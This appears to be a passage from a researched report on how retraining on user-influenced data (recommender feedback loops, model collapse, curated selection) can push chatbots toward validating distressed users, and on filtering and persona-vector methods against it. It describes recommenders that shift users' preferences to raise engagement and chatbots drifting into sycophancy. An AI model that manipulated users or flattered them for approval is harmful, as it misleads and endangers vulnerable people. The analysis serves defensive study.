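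## Evidence from recommender systems

Long before chatbots became popular, online shops, video sites and social networks were retraining models on behaviour those models had influenced. Their recommender systems choose the products, videos or posts that each person sees. Most social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, watch or comment (*Bonsai*, 2025). The platform shows people the highest-ranked items, records how they respond, and trains the next version of the model on those records.

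People mostly respond to what the platform shows them, so their clicks are a biased sample of what they like. Suppose a video app shows Martin 90 videos about grief and 10 about gardening. He watches 27 of the grief videos (30%) and 6 of the gardening videos (60%). A system that scores topics by counting views would score grief more than four times as high as gardening, although he is twice as likely to watch a gardening video when he sees one. It would then show him even more videos about grief.

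In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) correct for this by giving more weight to responses to items the system was unlikely to show. Dividing each count by the chance of showing that kind of video turns 27 into 27/0.9 = 30 and 6 into 6/0.1 = 60, which restores the right ratio. In one simulated test, their full method cut the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. But weighting can't recover Martin's opinion of a kind of video the app never shows him.

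### Simulations of repeated retraining

Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a live platform, so most studies of repeated retraining use simulated users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in every round, and each user picked one item, influenced by their taste and the item's rank. In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and observed it for 50 more. In the other, they retrained it in each of 90 rounds after a short start-up period.

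The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it kept rising for every method except random recommendation, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. The users who got the least value generally had the most overlap. Because the users' tastes never changed, a company looking only at the data would have wrongly concluded that tastes had converged.

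Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. Over 20 rounds, simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, and their estimated ratings joined the data for the next round. All three recommenders promoted increasingly popular films. If the data contain N ratings and the loop adds K more, for films whose average popularity is θ higher, the average popularity in the data rises by

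Kθ / (N + K).

With 1,000 old ratings, 100 new ones and a θ of 22, the average rises by 2. The next recommender learns from this higher average and adds its own bias towards popular films.

Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Their recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards the average of the original population, which men's ratings dominated. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to women being the minority. Another possible reason is that women had rated fewer films on average (about 144, against 174 for men), so the same number of added films would change their profiles more.

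Individuals' choices can become more varied while the population's choices become less varied. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. They retrained several recommenders every month for 24 simulated months and varied how often customers followed the recommendations. When customers always followed them, each customer's purchases were spread more evenly across categories, with inequality 11% to 35% lower than when customers never did. Yet with most of the recommenders, the population's purchases became more concentrated on popular categories, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

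If everyone adds the same few popular products to their usual shopping, each basket becomes more varied but the baskets become more alike. Barlacchi and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found the same pattern on a real shopping site.

The recommender LightGCN raised the similarity between customers by as much as 110%, while NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, lowered it by up to 33%. NeuMF also left collective diversity close to its original level.

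Krauth and colleagues found that training a recommender on responses to its own recommendations, rather than on responses to randomly chosen items, can make different users' recommendations less alike. This happened in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, but in a simulation based on film ratings, the feedback made recommendations more alike.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one. A recommender can treat users as too similar because it is too crude to represent their tastes, whatever data it learns from. Similarly, a chatbot may validate users more over several versions for reasons other than a feedback loop.

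### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation had fixed tastes, but a recommender might also get more clicks by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards them.

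The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over a longer period. The long-term recommender shifted users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one area. The short-term recommender did the same to a lesser degree, even though its training didn't reward it for changing preferences.

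To detect such shifts before deployment, Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 records of what users were offered and what they chose. The network estimated each user's current preferences and used them to predict the next choice. To simulate a new recommender, the researchers could then let it offer items, have the network predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

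They next needed a standard for deciding which shifts were suspicious. They used two, the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. The penalised recommender maximised

engagement + value by original preferences + value by natural preferences,

where the last two terms score the user's choices according to preferences that the recommender had not influenced.

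| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the highest engagement gave users nothing of value, judged by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this, but it also cut engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept. Training the penalised recommender on the network's simulated users worked nearly as well, with a total score of 15.5 instead of 16.1. However, the network underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised recommender. It put that recommender's value by users' original preferences at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

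Carroll and colleagues deliberately created a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results don't show how common manipulation is. In a separate experiment with about 1,500 real people, simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected what participants came to believe (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, 2026).

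A penalty of this kind would be hard to define for a chatbot. Random replies to a grieving man, unlike random video recommendations, are not a usable baseline. Penalising every departure from Martin's original preferences would also penalise recovery if he at first wanted to avoid his friends and later wanted to see them. People randomly assigned to a more neutral chatbot might provide a better baseline, although neutral replies can change people too.

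### Experiments and audits on real platforms

Some young people say that recommenders have led them to harmful material they weren't looking for. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating disorder centre for children and adolescents, 43% of whom reported being shown unsolicited content that promoted eating disorders as a lifestyle. The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* describes interviews with 27 British teenagers, in which participants spoke of exposure that built up over time. Neither study can separate the influence of the recommender from the influence of the young people's own viewing.

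An audit with automated accounts can control what each account watches. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the others searched for help with depression. After that, the accounts differed only in how long they watched.

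| How the account behaved | Share of its feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer | About 45% |
| Watched every video for the same short time | 16% to 20% |
| Skipped mental health videos and watched others for longer | 11% to 13% |

The original search made little difference to these shares, but it affected which videos appeared. Among accounts that lingered on mental health videos, those that had searched for distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, and those that had searched for help got the reverse. Both groups received potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

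So a recommender can respond strongly to a few extra seconds of attention, whether the viewer is interested, worried or unable to look away. But exposure fell when accounts in the audit stopped engaging. Jamie and colleagues think that a single search left a lasting trace even then, but this is hard to establish without accounts that never searched, since TikTok may show everyone some videos about mental health. The automated labels for harmful videos were also only moderately accurate. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier audits reproduced poorly and soon went out of date, so these percentages may not hold for long.

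*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential company document, first reported by Bloomberg, about an experiment TikTok ran on its users. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. It ran the test for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

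One of the users on the old version was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke the company's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. Asked about the document, TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest in safety, including systems that proactively remove content that breaks its rules.

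One person's feed can't show what the safer algorithm would have recommended or whether the videos contributed to his death. Comparing the two groups could show how much the ranking change reduced exposure, and perhaps whether it affected users' well-being. In August 2026, two US senators asked TikTok for the results, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

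Independent experiments have found that changing how feeds are ranked affects what people see, but have not found that it improves their mental health. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week study of 2,000 Bluesky users in which two alternative feeds reduced exposure to toxic political content compared with engagement-based ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) followed 9,386 people for six months, some with their platform's usual ranking and others with one of five alternatives. The alternatives affected polarisation, users' experience of the platform and the time they spent on it, but had no significant effect on mental health.

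This null result is evidence about typical users and rankings designed to reduce political hostility. It is weaker evidence about someone who is already distressed and whose feed is full of self-harm videos, because the average could hide a large effect on a small group. The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds, so it couldn't detect harms that arise when an entire school or platform uses the same ranking.

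### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

A recommender often updates daily from each person's clicks, and the TikTok accounts' feeds diverged within days. Each feed changed in response to that account's own viewing history, so the closest equivalents in a chatbot are changes that come from the current conversation and the memory feature. Retraining a chatbot takes longer and changes the model for everyone, so the TikTok results are weak evidence of how quickly retraining would make a chatbot more validating.

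The numbers from the simulations don't apply to chatbots either. A popular film accumulates clicks because the system can show the same film to thousands of people, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply each time. A habit such as siding with lonely people could still accumulate approval across many differently worded replies. A recommender can offer Martin only a video that someone has already made about disloyal friends, but a chatbot can write about his own friends by name. It can also question his conclusions in a way that fits his situation.

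Chatbot developers have more ways to oppose the drift than recommender developers do. They train on written rules, safety examples and clinicians' judgments as well as users' approval. A clinician can assess a reply to Martin, even one that no deployed model has ever given, but only Martin can say which film he enjoyed. Expert judgments give chatbot developers data from outside the loop, which recommenders largely lack. Developers still have to give the opposing goal enough weight. TikTok had built a safer feed but withheld it from millions of people to measure its effect on engagement.

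The problem of biased samples applies fully to chatbots, because users usually see only one reply to rate. Krauth and colleagues' correction would be hard to use directly, because the chance of generating any particular long reply is tiny. A developer could instead group replies into broad kinds, such as those that endorse a belief and those that question it, and make sure users sometimes receive each kind.

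Distressed users are a minority who share a model with everyone else, so a feedback loop could affect them more than the majority. But in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, the minority's recorded tastes moved towards the majority's. The equivalent for a chatbot would be giving distressed users the breezy agreement that most people enjoy, which is the opposite of learning to single them out.

A chatbot's incentive to change users' preferences depends on what its developer rewards. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies resembles Carroll and colleagues' short-term recommender, which also shifted preferences, though less than the long-term one did. Rewarding a chatbot for return visits, or for long-term satisfaction as OpenAI has proposed, would bring it closer to the long-term recommender.

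## Model collapse and training on replies that users selected

Research on models trained on their own writing has mostly concerned model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety over repeated rounds of training. For distressed users, the greater risk probably comes from user-selected data, meaning replies that a developer keeps for training because users liked, chose or shared them. Training on these replies moves a chatbot towards saying whatever users approve of.

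### How rare replies get lost

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains collapse mainly as a sampling problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies to lonely people suggests phoning a particular friend, and the developer trains the next model on 1,000 of these replies. The chance that none of them contains the suggestion is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learned only from those replies would never make the suggestion, and neither would successors trained only on its replies. Each round of training can lose more kinds of reply. The model loses rare cases first, and later its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

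The researchers showed this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, ended 20 to 28 points above the first model's 34. When the researchers mixed 10% of the original data into each round, performance fell only slightly.

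They generated the text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods overrepresent common outputs even if the model has learned the data perfectly. Chatbots usually choose words at random, roughly in proportion to their probabilities, which should slow the loss of rare outputs. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that, in a simple mathematical setting, the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data. A kind of reply with only a handful of examples could therefore disappear within a few rounds of training, while common kinds would last longer.

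### Keeping earlier data

In most of the early experiments on collapse, each round's synthetic (model-written) data replaced the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding the new data to everything collected before in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it kept performance level or improved it. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, so the larger training set doesn't explain the difference.

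A simpler kind of model shows why accumulation helps. If synthetic data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the synthetic data are instead added to the old data, each round's errors affect a smaller part of the pool, and the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

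A model can still get somewhat worse even when its error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image generator on faces and kept all the data, it continued to produce both men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. They also mention an earlier experiment, with a different model and much less data, in which performance deteriorated quickly even though they kept all the data.

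Hardt analyses training in which some of each round's text is fresh text from a fixed source outside the loop and the latest model generates the rest. If the model-generated fraction is λ, each round multiplies the model's distance from the fresh source by λ. The distance therefore halves every round when half the text is fresh. When only a tenth is fresh, 59% of the distance remains after five rounds, though the model still converges to the fresh source.

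The distance can still fall to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. The distance falls to zero if the share goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but if the share goes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half its starting value.

Keeping all the old data also slows recovery if the first model was bad. Hardt shows that when every round adds equal amounts of fresh and model-written text to a permanent pool, the distance falls only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A developer who kept every transcript from a sycophantic model would be protected against collapse but would take a long time to dilute the sycophancy.

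By 2026, the main remedy for model collapse, anchoring the training data in real human text, was no longer very controversial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the standard remedy, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that numerous studies have found that error stays bounded when developers keep the original data.

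The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) accepts that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophe, but cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as training continues. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only worsening error as collapse, so their result and the proof can both be true. *Position* (2026) focuses more on the risk to communities whose languages or dialects have little text, because synthetic text can easily swamp it.

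### What selection adds

Sampling errors alone don't change the average share of any kind of reply. If 20% of a model's replies are validating and only sampling errors change that share, Shumailov and colleagues' analysis implies an 80% chance that validating replies eventually disappear and a 20% chance that they become the only kind, so the average stays at 20%. When users select the replies, the average shifts, because their choices favour the same kind of reply in every round.

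Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In the paper's mathematical model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much users like that output. The next model learns to imitate the chosen outputs.

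If the developer trains only on these choices, the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of exp(r) / highest possible exp(r).

The rise continues as long as some outputs are more popular than others. Eventually, the model produces only the most popular of the outputs that the first model could produce. With large K, t rounds of selection reweight the outputs in the same way as one round of RLHF with an optimisation strength of t. Training on the outputs users chose therefore amounts to optimising for their approval, even though the developer needs no reward model and never sees a score.

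Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's replies to people like Martin are validating, and that selection multiplies the odds of a validating reply by e^0.2, or 1.22, each round. The odds would rise by about this much if users approved 85% of validating replies and 70% of others, and the developer trained only on approved replies. The table also shows what happens if each round includes some fresh data in which 20% of replies are validating.

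| Fresh share of each round's data | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 47% | 62% |
| 20% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| 50% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Hardt's result implies that even 10% fresh data would keep validation at 20% without selection, but validation triples with the same 10% when users select the replies. Fresh data still helps a great deal. However, the model settles between the fresh source and the users' choices, so a small share of fresh data is much less reassuring than the research on collapse suggests.

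The outcome also depends on how strongly users prefer validation. If users approved 85% of validating replies and 80% of other replies, validating replies would make up only 31% of the total after ten rounds without fresh data.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that selecting for one trait can change another that nobody selected for. They retrained an image generator on pictures that a separate classifier could recognise with high confidence, whatever the pictures showed. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, so the mix of objects became increasingly uneven. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the mix stayed roughly even and the classifier's confidence still rose. Users who chose a chatbot's replies for their warmth could similarly make it agree with users more often, if the warm replies also tended to agree more.

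### When a minority selects for something else

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider selections that don't reflect what most users want. In their scenario, a company pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform so that the rival's next model drifts away from what its real users want. They prove that the loop still moves towards genuine users' preferences if the two groups' rewards have a positive covariance, meaning that genuine users also tend to like the outputs that paid users favour. If the covariance is negative, the model may stop improving for its users or get worse, and adding real data doesn't always prevent this.

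The formula doesn't depend on users' motives, so it can also apply to honest users who disagree. Suppose nine in ten users slightly prefer a reply that questions a gloomy belief, and their selections multiply the odds of an endorsing reply by 0.82 each round. The tenth user strongly prefers endorsement, and that user's selections multiply the odds by 7.4. If 20% of replies endorse such beliefs at first, the share rises and settles near 41%, even though 90% of users prefer replies that question them. The majority chooses almost at random, so its selections carry little information, while the minority chooses endorsement nearly every time.

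These strengths are invented, and no study has shown that distressed users have stronger preferences than others. But a developer who asked only which reply most users prefer would miss this effect.

### When users' preferences change too

The calculations so far keep people's preferences fixed. In the study that retrained an image generator on simulated users' choices, Wei and colleagues let preferences and the model change together. They describe each output by a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and users' preferences by a matching list of weights. An output's reward is higher when the two lists match more closely, and users pick outputs with a probability proportional to exp(τ × reward), where τ is how sharply they discriminate. Each round then has two steps:

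next share of an output = (1 − η) × its share in the reference data + η × its current share × selection weight

next preferences = (1 − β) × current preferences + β × average features of the new model's outputs

The reference data are a fixed set from outside the loop, and η is the fraction of training data that users selected. The selection weight is above 1 for outputs that users pick more often than average. In the second equation, preferences move towards what the model now produces at rate β.

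If users select all the data, the loop can settle on any single kind of output, with the model producing only that kind and users wanting only that kind. Which kind it settles on depends on the starting point. In the validation example, the equations start with 20% of replies validating and a user preference that multiplies the odds of such replies by e^0.2.

| How far preferences move towards the model each round | Validating replies after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
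|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 59% | 100% |
| 10% | 27% | 14% | 0% |

When users' preferences change slowly, their selections train the model to give the validation they initially wanted. But if preferences change quickly, users get used to the model's mostly non-validating replies before their selections have changed it much, and validating replies disappear. In theory, users could therefore come to value careful replies if the first model is careful, or sycophantic replies if it is sycophantic.

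The proof that a kind of output with an initial advantage will take over covers fewer cases than these calculations. For outputs with unrelated features, it requires that this kind already make up more than 87.5% of the model's output and that users' preferences already be close to it. In the experiments, however, aeroplanes took over from a starting share of about 10%. Making preferences change faster, at 30% per round, slowed the takeover but didn't prevent it. The simulated users started with a very strong preference for aeroplanes, which then recovered as aeroplanes became more common.

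### How much reference data is enough

With enough reference data, the starting point stops mattering and the loop always settles in the same place. Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if

η × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1,

where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) measures how sensitive retraining is to a change in the model, and L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ) measures how sensitive it is to a change in preferences.

This condition is very demanding. Even if users barely discriminate between outputs, with τ close to zero, less than a sixth of the data can be user-selected. The limit falls to about 0.3% when τ is 1, and to less than one part in ten billion when τ is 5, the value used in the main experiments. The researchers note that the condition assumes the worst case, and their image generator needed much less reference data than this to stay diverse.

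| Reference share of each round's data | Aeroplanes when users first prefer them |
|---|---|
| None | More than 95% after 20 rounds |
| 50% | Settles around 50% |
| 80% | Below 50%, with the other kinds of picture still above 8% each |
| 90% | Close to the original 10% |

With 90% reference data, users who first preferred cats ended up with almost the same mix. With 50% reference data, aeroplanes did not replace everything else, but they still became five times as common as before. In the earlier validation example, 50% reference data held the share at 24% because those users had a much weaker preference.

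Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce the amount needed. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures. An evenly mixed reference set missed this target for all four even when it supplied half of the data. A set consisting almost entirely of these four met the target when it supplied a third. A chatbot developer could similarly fill the reference data with replies that disagree gently, instead of a typical sample of conversations.

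The method did less well with text. GPT-2, an old and small language model, wrote news articles whose mix of topics didn't match its training data, even when all of that data was reference data. When a specially designed reference set made up 90% of the data, world news reached 14% of the articles, just below the 15% target. As expected, however, sport made up more than 90% of the articles by the tenth round when the simulated users preferred it and the researchers used no reference data.

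### When a loop amplifies a bias and when it stays bounded

A model can also exaggerate a bias in its data without anyone selecting its outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a model that labels photographs of female health workers. Suppose that two thirds are nurses, one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every one a nurse, and the next model will learn from those labels. If the model instead assigns the label "nurse" two thirds of the time, it will mislabel many photographs but leave the overall proportion unchanged.

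Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose that each round adds m examples from people and k from the model to a growing pool, and that the model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. The bias can then never move further from its original value than

((m + k) / m) × δ.

If a chatbot validates users 2 percentage points more often than its training data does and writes 80% of the new examples, its validation rate can't rise by more than 10 points in total, however many rounds of training follow. If it writes 98% of them, the limit is 100 points, which offers no protection because a percentage can't rise by more than that anyway.

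Their experiments show how much δ matters. In one, half of the pictures given to an image classifier showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, a model labelled the gender of people in scenes such as cooking, where 70% of the people in the data were women. It answered "female" 90% of the time before the feedback rounds began and 97% of the time within 16 rounds. In scenes where most of the people were men, the bias toward "male" grew.

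With text, the method of choosing words made a large difference. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model used a form of random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search. The increase with beam search was more than the estimated limit allowed. These results support the suspicion that beam search made collapse look worse in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

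Taori and Hashimoto's limit assumes that people keep sending the same kinds of input and don't select among the outputs. Counting selection as part of δ includes it in the limit. In the validation example, selection adds at most 5 points per round. With half the data fresh, the limit is therefore 10 points and the actual increase is about 4. With a tenth fresh, the limit is 50 points and the actual increase is about 42.

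### What counts as fresh data

All these results rely on data that the model being trained hasn't influenced. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, which still prevented collapse because they stayed the same from round to round. Data can therefore stabilise a loop even if it isn't written by humans or of high quality.

But human writing may no longer be independent of chatbots. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which writing with a language model changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text, and a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions. If Martin writes to a friend after months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, the letter is human-written, but the chatbot may have shaped what he says about his other friends.

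In the validation example, suppose that half of the supposedly fresh text validates as often as the current model does, and the other half stays at 20%. If fresh text makes up half of each round's data, validation settles at 28%, compared with 24% when all the fresh text stays at 20%. If it makes up a tenth, validation settles at 78% instead of 62%. Chatbot influence on fresh text therefore does the most harm when a developer uses only a small amount of it.

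Shumailov and colleagues expect developers to have an advantage if they hold text from before language models spread or have direct access to human writing. They also predict that data on people's interactions with language models will become increasingly valuable. Those interactions are a poor substitute for outside data when training a chatbot to respond to distressed users, because the chatbot has influenced both sides of the conversation. Replies that clinicians write without seeing the chatbot's answer would be less influenced by it, although clinicians also use chatbots, which may affect how they write.

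### Which replies might disappear first

Replies that are both rare and less liked by users than the alternatives would be the most likely to be lost, because sampling can drop rare replies and selection can filter out less-liked ones. Gentle disagreement and the suggestion that a user talk to a particular person in their life are plausible examples, since both can disappoint a user who wants comfort now. This is a hypothesis, and none of these studies tracked such replies.

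Suppose that 5% of replies to lonely people disagree gently, and that selection divides the odds of such a reply by 1.22 each round. After ten rounds, their share would fall to 0.7%. If the next training set contained 200 replies to lonely people, there would be a 24% chance that none of them disagreed gently, compared with almost no chance at the start. Selection could therefore make a kind of reply rare enough for sampling to eliminate it.

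Developers deliberately train chatbots to mention crisis lines, so those referrals could survive or even become more common while more personal suggestions disappeared. A count of all referrals would then look stable even if the chatbot no longer asked Martin which of his friends he might call.

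## Filtering and rewriting conversations before training

Developers can interrupt the feedback loop by changing the training data. The options range from removing all conversations with distressed users to keeping the users' messages and writing better replies.

| Choice | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude users or topics | Imitation, ratings and prompts from the excluded conversations | Validation learned from everyone else; A/B tests |
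| Remove identifying details | Exposure of private information | Every route from a conversation to the next model |
| Drop harmful replies | Imitation of the replies the filter catches | Milder replies; their ratings, unless those go too |
| Ignore ratings from crisis conversations | Those users' direct influence on the reward | Imitation; ratings from other emotional conversations |
| Cap each user's contribution | A few heavy users dominating the data | Habits that many users reward a little |
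| Keep the message and write a new reply | Imitation of the old reply | The old model's earlier replies, kept as context; the new writer's habits |

### Excluding users or topics

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to find and exclude severe conversations from a set of 900,000. If one in 300 is severe, as in the study of Claude, the set contains 3,000 severe conversations. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

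| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,850 | 17,940 | 20,790 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 879,060 | 879,210 |

The classifier misses 150 severe conversations, and about 86% of those it flags are not severe.

Deleting everything flagged would still cut severe conversations from one in 300 to about one in 5,900, while removing only 2% of the others. But the false alarms would probably be mostly conversations that resemble a crisis. If 60,000 of the ordinary conversations concern grief, loneliness or quarrels, and two thirds of the false alarms are among them, the developer loses a fifth of those conversations. The 150 missed conversations are also unlikely to be typical of the severe ones, since people who only hint at suicide are harder to detect than people who mention it.

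A second classifier could recheck the flagged conversations. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, only 12% of the conversations both flagged would be false alarms, but missed conversations would rise to about 290. In practice, two classifiers often make mistakes on the same conversations, so the second would help less.

Public chat datasets show how much automated detectors can miss. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 chatbots. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 863 for self-harm, but the researchers found many potentially harmful conversations it had not flagged. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity detectors on another million conversations. At least one detector flagged 10.5% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both, and manual checks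 suggested that most flags raised by only one detector were correct.

These tools were also built to detect toxic content, and nothing Martin or his chatbot wrote would count as toxic. In WildChat, almost 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual.

Excluding all of a distressed user's conversations removes more data than necessary, because distress often passes. Someone who wrote in despair in March may only want help with a tax form in June. The company would also have to keep a list of people it believed had been in crisis, which is sensitive information. Even if it excluded every distressed user, the model could still learn to agree with cheerful users and then do the same with distressed ones.

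### Removing identifying details

A privacy filter removes names, addresses and similar details, while a behavioural filter removes bad examples. A privacy filter that deleted Martin's name from his transcript would leave in the remark about his worthless friends, and the next model could learn it just as easily.

Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about cleaning chat data concerns privacy. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI says in *Consumer privacy* that it works to remove personal identifiers from training sets wherever possible, but acknowledges in *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that some personal information may remain. It has also released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks such information in text.

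In these documents, neither company discloses whether it removes bad replies to distressed users, ignores ratings from crisis conversations or limits how much one person contributes. They may do all of these things. OpenAI has described filtering for a behaviour in at least one other case, when it removed mentions of goblins.

The two public datasets handle privacy differently. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained identifying details, but kept unsafe conversations for research. Zhao and colleagues masked the details and kept the conversation. If Martin named his friends, the first method would delete the whole conversation, including the chatbot's reply, while the second would only mask the names. Deleting whole conversations to protect privacy can therefore unintentionally leave fewer conversations about personal topics.

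Masking also misses a lot. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a different detector on samples of WildChat and still found possible identifiers in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the exposure, because many of the names came from stories and may have been fictional. But almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters that these detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user wrote about feeling lonely while their parents were divorcing, and the message contained no name to mask. WildChat's creators have since added labels for toxic prompts and removed data when users asked, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026).

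### Finding harmful replies inside the model

The simplest behavioural filter is a second model that judges each reply. In the experiment with simulated users, such filters removed obvious harm, but the trained model then learned subtler ways to steer people. Another approach is to examine what happens inside the model when it processes a reply.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its internal activity, which it uses to choose each word. In Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, researchers used this activity to track character traits. To find the vector for sycophancy, they had the model write sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, then subtracted the average activity for the non-sycophantic replies from the average for the sycophantic ones. The further a reply's activity lies in the direction of this vector, the more sycophantic the reply tends to be.

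Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula that the persona-vector method uses to score a training example:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here x is the user's message, y is the reply in the training data, and y′ is the reply the model would write by itself. The function a gives the average activity for a reply, and the dot product with v measures how far that activity lies along the direction. If the reply disparaging Martin's friends measures 5 and the model's own reply measures 2, the score is 3, and training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own reply also measures 5, the score is zero. The example is just as bad, but training on it would change the model little.

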